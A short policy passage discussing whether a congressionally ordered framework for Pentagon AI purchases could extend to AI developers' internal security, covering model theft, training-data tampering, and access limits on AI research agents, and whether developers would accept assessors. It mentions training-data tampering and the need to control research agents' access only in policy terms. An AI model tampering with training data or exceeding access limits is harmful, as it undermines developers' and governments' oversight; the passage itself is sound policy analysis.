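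The framework Congress ordered for the Pentagon's AI purchases could cover a little of AI developers' internal security, because it deals with model theft and tampering with training data. To cover research agents properly, the government would have to make the developer's internal access limits a condition of purchase and send assessors to check them. Developers would probably resist opening their research networks to assessors, and federal sales are a small enough share of their revenue that they could refuse.
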